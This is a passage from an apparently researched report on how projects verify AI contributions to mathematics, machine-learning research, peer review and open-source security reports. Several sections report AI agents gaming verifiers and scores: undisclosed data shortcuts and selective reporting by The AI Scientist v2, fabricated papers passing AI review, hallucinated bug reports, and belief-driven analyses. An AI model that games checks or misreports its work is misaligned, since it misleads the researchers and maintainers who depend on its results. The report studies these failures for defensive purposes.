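Bolan and colleagues describe several limits to this guarantee. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, could contain a bug, though such bugs are rare. Lean also lets users assume statements without proving them, and one false assumption is enough to prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. The project therefore used a separate tool to confirm that proofs relied only on a small set of trusted assumptions, partly as a precaution against AI tools that might exploit a loophole. It also rechecked proofs with a second, largely independent checker.

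Checking a proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept a one-line proof, because every even number is the sum of 1 and another odd number. The proof is correct, but the theorem isn't about primes, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice.

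The questions in the Equational Theories Project all had the same form, which limited this risk because people could review a few definitions instead of millions of separate statements. A project that accepts a new theorem from each contributor has to review each statement. The checker still saves reviewers a lot of work, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

### EinsteinArena

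EinsteinArena is an open platform where AI agents work on unsolved mathematical problems. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI launched it on 19 March 2026. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* that the platform's agents had set 11 records by May.

Each problem has a public verifier that scores every submission. Agents can run it on their own computers before submitting. They can also download the best solutions so far and discuss them on a message board. To take first place, a submission must beat the leader by a minimum margin, so that rounding differences don't change the ranking.

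To register, an agent must solve a small computational puzzle of a kind that slows mass registration. The platform doesn't ask who runs the agent. One party could therefore open many accounts, but that wouldn't make an invalid solution valid. The extra accounts could do more harm on the message board, where misleading posts would waste other agents' time.

The best-known record concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, but any valid arrangement of n balls proves that it is at least n. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, until a mathematician found an arrangement of 592 in 2022. Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve then found one of 593.

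Agents on EinsteinArena looked for an arrangement of 594 balls. The verifier adds up all the overlaps between balls, so a valid arrangement scores exactly zero. Several agents made small improvements to an arrangement that scored about 0.156. Then alpha_omega_agents found a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others reduced the overlaps further. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, used a faster method to shrink them to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Many of the numbers describing the arrangement were almost whole numbers, so KawaiiCorgi rounded them, which removed the overlaps completely.

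To confirm this result, a computer only has to compare each of the 176,121 pairs of balls, so nobody needs to know who runs KawaiiCorgi. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the arrangement to 600 balls and later to 604. Strangers' agents therefore raised the record by one, and work directed by the organisers raised it by another ten.

The other records vary in importance. For packing 21 circles into a rectangle, the score rose only from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. For a problem related to the prime number theorem, it rose from 0.921 to 0.995, but the comparison is with AlphaEvolve, and people already had much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) says that the organisers' own agents held the record on the Erdős minimum overlap problem in April.

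### A verifier also needs checking

The kissing-number verifier wasn't accurate enough at first. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, which is too few to distinguish a distance of 2 from one that is 10⁻⁵⁰ smaller. A verifier using such numbers could accept an arrangement in which balls overlap. The organisers improved the verifier overnight while agents were competing, and eventually used 80-digit arithmetic. Even that can't prove that a tiny overlap is exactly zero, but whole-number coordinates allow an exact check.

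Bianchi and colleagues write that they often had to strengthen their verifiers against invalid solutions, unstable calculations and numbers too large for the computer to handle. They also audited the verifiers by hand. A project that ignores its contributors' identities therefore still needs people it trusts to maintain the verifier.

Some verifiers check only a sample. In the problem related to the prime number theorem, a solution has to satisfy a condition for every number from 1 upwards. The verifier tests 10 million random values, none more than ten times the largest number in the submission, so it can't detect failures above that limit. If the condition fails for one in 10 million of the values within the range, the verifier has a 37% chance of missing the failure. If it draws new values each time, an agent that submits the same faulty solution three times has a 75% chance of passing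 at least once.

### Autoresearch and the untrusted pool

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent experiment on the training of a language model. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on, called the validation set. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise reverses it. It isn't allowed to edit the file that contains the scoring code.

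Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11%. *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, gives the same 11% but reports 276 experiments and 29 improvements for a two-day run.

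In a March 2026 interview on the podcast No Priors, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, Karpathy proposed opening this work to strangers, with an untrusted pool of workers searching for improvements and a trusted pool verifying them. Trying 700 changes at five minutes each takes about 58 hours of computing, but rerunning the best one to verify it takes five minutes. Karpathy also pointed out that the project would have to run strangers' code, which is a security risk. EinsteinArena has less of this problem because its agents submit solutions as data rather than programs.

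Others soon built a shared version called autoresearch@home, in which more than 80 agents ran over 2,300 experiments in four days. When an agent beats the best score, all the others start from its version. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it can spread a lucky result just as fast.

### Why thousands of attempts select for luck

The score of a five-minute run depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting values and the selection of texts in the validation set. If the combined effect of chance has a standard deviation of one point, and an agent counts any gain of more than two points as a success, a useless change will pass 2.3% of the time.

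| Useless changes tried | Expected to pass | Average gain of the luckiest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 23 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 228 | 3.9 points |

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 changes improve the model, by three points each. About eight of these will pass, along with about 23 useless ones, so almost three quarters of the changes that pass will be useless even though nobody cheated.

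Rerunning an experiment with different random numbers will expose a change that was lucky in training or a contributor who lied about the score. But it won't expose a change that happens to suit the particular texts in the validation set, because that change will do well on them every time.

The remedy is a held-out test, which uses texts not used in the search. If the project retests the 31 apparent discoveries with new texts and new random numbers, about seven of the eight real improvements will pass again. Of the 23 useless changes, only 0.5 will pass on average.

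The project could instead require a larger gain when contributors have tried more changes. To keep the chance of accepting any of 1,000 useless changes below 5%, it would need a threshold of about 3.9 points, but only about two of the ten real improvements would then pass. Unlike a fresh test, this approach also requires knowing how many changes contributors tried, and strangers may not report their failures.

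The fresh test becomes less reliable if contributors can take it repeatedly, because they will start to pick candidates that score well by luck on the new texts too. So the project should keep the texts secret, test only the best candidates and replace the texts regularly.

Autoresearch shows signs of this problem. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and that Karpathy acknowledged the risk of testing hundreds of changes against one validation set. The 11% gain on a larger model is good evidence that at least some improvements were real, since luck in the small model's training runs would not carry over.

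An exact verifier rejects every wrong answer, no matter how many an agent submits. If an agent tries a million arrangements of 594 balls, the verifier will reject every one in which balls overlap.

### When agents pursue the score

Agents can also raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. In autoresearch, for example, an agent's training code might secretly include the validation texts. The model would then predict those texts very well, and the project would get the same high score when it reran the code. A test on fresh texts would show that the model had learned nothing useful.

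An agent can follow the rules and still find something of little value. The largest gain in one autoresearch session came from halving the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between updates. A smaller batch allows more updates in the five-minute runs that were scored, but it may not help in a training run that lasts for weeks. Researchers have to decide whether five-minute runs are a good guide to longer ones.

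Bianchi and colleagues say that agents on EinsteinArena optimise "aggressively" against the scoring function. They don't report how many submissions exploited a fault in a verifier, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether the agents understood their solutions were invalid. The Foldit results do measure the gap between a score and its goal, since 62% of the top designs that the developers tested did not fold well. But those designs came from people, and an imperfect energy estimate could explain the failures even if nobody tried to exploit it.

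How much of the verifier to publish depends on how closely its score matches the goal. If the goal is to arrange balls without overlaps, a public verifier helps everyone find good solutions and spot faults in its code. If the score comes from a sample of texts, the project can publish the scoring code but should keep the final test texts secret.

### Which parts of science have a cheap verifier?

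Karpathy's own rule is that a problem is unsuitable for autoresearch if nobody can evaluate the result. Many results fall somewhere in between, because a program can check part of what matters:

| Result | What a program can check cheaply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of balls | Whether any of them overlap | Whether a better arrangement exists |
| Formal proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the statement means what people intended |
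| Faster computer code | Its speed, and its output on test cases | Its output in other cases |
| Change to model training | The score on held-out text | Whether it helps larger models |
| Protein design | Its estimated energy | Whether the real protein folds that way |
| New drug | Its predicted binding to a target | Whether it is safe and works in patients |
| Wildlife record | Whether the date and place are plausible | Whether the observer identified the animal correctly |
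| Literature review | Whether the cited papers exist | Whether it represents them fairly |

For drugs and new materials, the decisive test is a physical experiment, and some hypotheses take years to test. adlrocha argues that designing a good score then becomes a large part of the research. An easily computed score can still help by narrowing thousands of candidates to the few worth testing in a laboratory. The project can ignore who proposed those candidates, but it has to either trust whoever runs the experiment or have someone else repeat it.

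Even in mathematics, a verifier works much better for successes than for failures. An agent that finds an arrangement of 605 balls can prove it by submitting the coordinates. If an agent reports 10,000 failed attempts, the project would have to repeat the search or trust the agent. Such reports save others from repeating the work, but a project that accepts them still needs to know something about who sent them.

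## Can AI agents review one another's research?

AI agents can find many of the errors in a research paper, including some that human reviewers missed. They are much worse at deciding whether to believe the paper, though they do better at this when they can read the code and a record of the work as well as the finished text.

### Why a study is harder to check than a label

A project can settle whether a photograph shows a hyena by having ten people vote, but ten researchers studying the same question would write ten different papers, so it can't count votes in the same way. Reviewers could vote on whether to accept a paper, but people disagree about that too. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a second committee would have changed 23% of the decisions, according to *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026).

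A paper's text may also leave out the most important choice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems datasets in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so no valid method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or generated new data, and its papers did not always mention this.

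The system also let test results influence which experiment it reported. When choosing among five experiments, it picked the one with the best training and validation results 82% of the time and never picked the worst. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment in training had the best test score, the system picked that experiment 49% of the time. A reader of the finished paper would see only the chosen experiment.

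### Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers based on both sets of reviews.

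| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. GPT-5's and Claude's scores came within about a point of the human experts' scores, but a reviewer who gave every paper the same middling score might come just as close, so this doesn't show that the two models could tell good papers from bad ones. The experts also saw only papers that the AI reviewers liked, so we can't tell from the conference how many of the other 174 papers were good.

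The AI reviewers were good at noticing contradictions within a paper. All three found mismatches between one paper's abstract and its contents, and one noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. But Gemini called another paper "technically flawless," while the human expert suspected that some of its experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the good results.

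Some human reviewers objected to the papers' research questions. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. People also reviewed 140 papers from another automated system, described in *FARS* (2026), and only 16 had an average score high enough for acceptance.

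False references were common at Agents4Science. The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work and found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, or 44%. The other 142 each had at least one reference it couldn't match, though some of those works may exist and be hard to find. Human reviewers miss false references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 fabricated citations, including one that gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname", in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

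Other factual errors are harder to catch automatically. One team at Agents4Science used AI to study car towing in San Francisco, and the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the rules. The economist Min Min Fong found the mistake by checking the original source. A reviewer looking only for contradictions would have missed it if the paper had used the wrong date throughout.

### How AI reviewers judged unsound papers

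In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that the models would accept about 32% of real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent had written them. With a slightly lower threshold, they accepted up to 82%.

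The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. o3 raised integrity concerns most often, in 26% to 51% of papers, but gave 26% to 52% of those papers a score high enough for acceptance. The other two models raised concerns about no more than 8% of papers, and o4-mini gave at least half of the papers it had concerns about an acceptance-level score.

Asking the models to look for fabrication during review did not solve this. At least one model raised a concern about 86% of papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. On a mix of real and fabricated papers, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated ones but also 45% of the real ones. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

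Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrules the flag. This rule would stop reviewers from ignoring their own concerns, but with o3 as the reviewer, it would send almost half of all honest papers to senior reviewers.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. An invented result can look exactly like a real one, so even a very good reviewer may need more than the text to detect it.

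### Do AI reviewers favour AI writing?

In a simulation for *LLM-REVal* (2025), all three models used as reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than comparable papers by people. People then compared the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, without knowing which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%, but there were only 30 judgments, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI reviewers were also more likely to have misjudged these pairs than others, because the pairs were chosen for their large score gaps.

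*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from real conferences, using vocabulary to estimate which texts had AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher.

The apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the papers. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write reviews on its own, its scores were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. For a project that receives many weak papers, such closely grouped scores are a bigger problem than a small preference for AI writing would be.

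### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data because they may make different choices about whom to include, what to measure and which statistical model to use. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies, with at least five people working independently on each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a small tolerance of the original result.

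AI analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data, much as human analysts do. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. Twenty-nine human teams had already studied one of these datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The AI analysts also split on whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political views, they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

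Bertran and colleagues then varied the prompt's framing of the task. Urging agents to search for supporting evidence affected their conclusions much more than calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, which made only a modest difference. With the strongest encouragement, the share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the prompt called it implausible. An AI auditor that read the full record of every run rejected 57% of analyses from strongly encouraged agents and 23% of those from agents given a neutral prompt. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the gap in support for the hypothesis but did not eliminate it.

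In another experiment, stating a belief in the prompt was enough to change agents' conclusions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short paragraph for or against a belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. When the question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, agents with pro-immigration prompts tended to report a positive effect, and agents with anti-immigration prompts tended to report a negative one. The gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The gap between agents shrank but did not disappear when the team scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

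The amount of searching may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran's experiment. After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they tried more models, and they then tended to report one that suited their belief.

Reviewers saw little wrong with most of these analyses. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The AI and the human majority agreed on 70% of that sample. But two reviewers passing reports at random at those rates would also agree about 70% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI could tell which reports were flawed.

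A vote among the agents would not settle the question either. Of 4,392 immigration analyses that passed AI review, 71% found a negative effect. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country leaned strongly negative, while those using the number of new arrivals leaned positive, so the result of a vote would depend heavily on how many agents happened to choose each measure.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that researchers could reasonably have done. To calculate it, a project finds the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, then doubles the smaller share. If 1.5% of analyses give a result at least as low, the m-value is 0.03. If researchers had picked at random from these analyses, 5% would have m-values below 0.05. Among the human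 analyses of immigration, 13.5% did, which suggests that people also favoured unusual results.

Mapping the possible analyses cost about $100 for this question, far less than organising dozens of human teams. But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. If most agents use a poor measure, a researcher who uses a better one may look extreme. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask why someone chose an analysis, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

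### New infrastructure or better AI reviewers?

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo argues that science needs new infrastructure for checking research. Scientists can question a human colleague, who risks their reputation by giving misleading answers. An agent has no career to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result. Mo proposes that research tools automatically record prompts, outputs and decisions. Programs would do routine checks, people would inspect a random sample and anything flagged, and experts would fully review high-stakes claims.

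*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking that their findings were new.

Careless writing and careless reviewing may also encourage each other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory work and papers designed to please reviewers, and reviewers who choose between careful checks and shortcuts. If more authors write to please reviewers, the reviewing workload grows and shortcuts become more attractive, which in turn makes such papers more rewarding. Under some conditions, the community settles into a stable state with either good habits or bad ones, and a small reform can't move it out of the bad state.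 The model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how this could happen but not how likely it is.

The case for relying on AI reviewers is that they already find errors that people miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to read published AI papers, and it found an average of 5.9 mistakes in each NeurIPS paper from 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported across several venues and confirmed 263, or 83%. That confirmation rate doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed, or how many would change a paper's conclusion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about an AI review trial at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy but found them poor at separating serious problems from minor ones.

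In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see how many each AI system would miss. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Combining reviewers works better here than in a vote, because only one reviewer has to point out an error. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

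However, combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) counted them for short computer programs. Eight readings by one model found 30% of the faulty programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by models from three families found 48% but wrongly flagged 36%.

Someone has to check an AI reviewer's work, which is why Mo objects that using AI to check AI only moves the problem. But people can do this without checking every review. They can plant known errors, as Litvak did, and measure how many the AI reviewer finds, much as a project tests contributors with gold items. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and they should include mistakes that the author and the reviewing model might both make.

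Mo also estimates that the gap between scientific output and the capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. This assumes that output grows as fast as the length of the tasks AI can complete while checking capacity stays constant, but AI reviewers are already adding to it. Mo's argument for better records is much stronger than this estimate, because AI reviewers need those records too.

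### What code and data add

Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could find four kinds of flaw in automated research, such as training on the test data or reporting only the best results. Half of the projects had the flaw in question. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. A later version of the study, cited by Liu and colleagues, reported 54% and 82%.

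Even with the code and logs, the auditor in the first version found 78% of the flaws but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten projects in 100 were flawed, it would flag about eight of them along with 27 sound ones, and a person would still have to look at all 35.

Simple programs can do part of the reviewing without false alarms of this kind. In one of Dong's experiments, a program traced every number in a report to the results file and the log. It caught all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A project can use both, since each can catch faults that the other misses.

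Rerunning the code goes a step further, because it shows whether the code produces the reported numbers at all. It doesn't show that the code is right. If an agent replaced a failed download with random numbers and saved the random seed, a rerun would recreate the same false data and the same result. Different flaws need different checks:

| Flaw | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Two numbers in the paper disagree | Reading the paper |
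| A reported number didn't come from the code | Rerunning the code |
| The code invents missing data | Reading the code |
| The author left out failed experiments | Reading the full log |
| The result depends on one debatable choice | Analysing the data in other ways |
| The original data are wrong | Checking the source or collecting new data |
| The question isn't worth asking | Asking an expert in the field |

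A log is useful only if it is complete. A contributor who wants to hide failed experiments could delete them from the log before submitting it, or run them somewhere else. A project can make this harder by running the agents on its own computers and keeping the log itself, but then it has to pay for the computing.

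## What have open projects learned from large numbers of AI contributions?

Open projects have learned that AI contributions can overwhelm the people who check them even when most are accurate. In 2025 the main problem was false or worthless submissions. By late 2026 the developers of the program curl were getting several times as many security reports, most of which described real faults. They found these harder to handle than the earlier bad submissions because there were so many.

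### How curl dealt with false reports

curl transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security vulnerability. From 2019 the project paid for genuine ones, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, writes Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

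By then, many people were submitting whatever a chatbot told them. About 20% of that year's reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only 5% identified a genuine vulnerability. The share of genuine reports had once been about one in six, according to LWN, a news site on free software. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a report of a crash in a function that doesn't exist, with an invented debugging session.

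Each report to curl's security team took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 is genuine, that is 30 to 240 hours of work per real vulnerability. Some of the team's seven members may have had only three hours a week for curl.

Several of curl's remedies failed. When its form began asking reporters whether they had used AI, people admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee but thought it would be hostile for an open project. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

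Starting in March, false reports almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg puts the share of reports that identified genuine vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Ending payments may have helped, but the models were also improving. In an informal poll, developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models were the main cause.

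### When curl's reports became good

The number of reports kept rising, and by May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). Good reports also take longer to handle. The team can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the fault is real, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it, write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code and publish a warning.

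The developers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. They recovered and caught up on other work, and no emergency arose, but Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the pause. On 14 October the project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October. A week later he was sorting through about ten new reports a day.

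That surge led to a bigger change, which Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Since 26 October, reporters have had to post all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. More than 90% of reports in recent years were less serious than that. Outsiders can now help judge a report and fix the fault, but attackers get slightly longer to exploit it. The team also became stricter about which faults it counts as vulnerabilities.

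In November curl received 45 reports at once from Anthropic, whose OSS-Scanner service uses AI to look for security faults in important free software. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the developers confirmed five vulnerabilities, classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The patch suggested in one of the rejected reports would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

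The AI was right that something needed fixing 91% of the time, but right that it was a security risk only 11% of the time. A reproducer, a short test that triggers the fault, can show whether something needs fixing but not whether it is a security risk. Many of the faults AI finds in curl occur only with a combination of settings that no real program is likely to use.

Stenberg's slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security software, so it has an interest in making unfiltered AI scans look expensive.

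AI also brought curl more help. By 21 November, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and Stenberg wrote in an email that day that many of them had clearly used AI. Volunteers were submitting fixes for problems described in the newly public reports. But some seemed not to understand the code their agents had written, so curl now allows each contributor only two unfinished proposals at a time. People still approve every change, and AI review programs help find mistakes.

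The backlog remained in early December. Anthropic sent another 25 findings, and the developers put them off until after the next release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December.

### arXiv's tighter rules

arXiv is a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is suitable for the site but not that its results are right, so arXiv has no equivalent of curl's share of confirmed reports. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

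A study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year:

- **Late 2025:** The computer science section began requiring peer review for survey articles and opinion papers. AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write", according to an arXiv press release that 404 Media quotes.
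- **January 2026:** First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address from a university or research institute used to be enough, as Library Learning Space (2026) explains.
- **May 2026:** Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban.
- **October 2026:** Each person can submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit.

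arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Moderators can check for these signs quickly, but an author who removes them can still submit an invented result. Wikipedia adopted a similar test in August 2025, letting administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that contain invented references or remarks meant for the chatbot's user. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can punish enough authors, since Zhao's team expects thousands of papers with invented references every year.

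The monthly limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can get around it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence that the limit failed, since October is usually busier than September and most researchers never submit three papers in a month. A better test would be whether the moderators' workload fell.

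Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit on submissions lets moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. Someone using AI can get from a question to a result in days, and the limit applies whether that person's papers are good or bad. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website erdosproblems.com lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which are still unsolved. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about.

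Finding those papers was useful but produced no new mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao therefore keeps a public record that lists new AI solutions separately from rediscoveries, literature searches and formal versions of known proofs. He warns that people rarely report failures, so the record can't show how often AI succeeds.

One Google DeepMind team did count its failures. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on 700 problems marked open. Mathematicians then graded 200 of its proposed solutions:

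| Result | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. The most instructive result is the 50 misreadings, in which the system usually relied on loose wording that made a problem easy.

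A formal proof doesn't prevent this mistake. In November 2025 an AI system from the company Harmonic proved a version of Problem 124 in Lean, but it was easier than another version Erdős had posed, which remained open. Reviewers of a formal proof do only have to check the statement, though. A later Google DeepMind agent settled nine of 353 problems that people had already translated into Lean, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

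### How Community Notes scores strangers' ratings

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections or context to posts. Contributors need an established account and a verified phone number, but nobody vets their knowledge. Since July 2025, outside developers' AI systems have also been able to write notes. Only people can rate notes, as helpful (scored 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

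X could show the notes with the highest average rating, but the larger political side would then win most disputes. Instead, its published formula predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The two f values place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after removing the part explained by raters' viewpoints. X's main model normally shows a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40.

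The software has no information about anyone's politics. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until its predictions fit the past ratings as closely as possible. Two users who often disagree about notes end up on opposite sides of the scale.

Suppose the average rating μ is 0.30, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A partisan note gets an average of 0.90 from one side and 0.10 from the other. The model has to satisfy 0.30 + i_n + f_n = 0.90 and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0.10, so i_n is 0.20 and f_n is 0.40. Another note gets 0.75 from both sides:

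| | Partisan note | Note that both sides like |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the first side | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the second side | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Plain average if 90% of raters are on the first side | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Note's score, i_n | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

A plain average would favour the partisan note, but the model does not, because its viewpoint terms already account for the first side liking that note. The full calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for the viewpoint terms. The penalty therefore keeps i_n close to zero for a note with only a few ratings, and it leads the model to attribute a note's popularity to viewpoint when viewpoint could explain it.

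This formula partly addresses correlated errors. It discounts agreement among people who usually agree, whereas the Dawid-Skene model can count a group's shared habits as skill. But the formula corrects only for the main division of opinion, so a note that repeats a false claim will score well if people on both sides believe the claim.

### AI-written notes and coordinated raters

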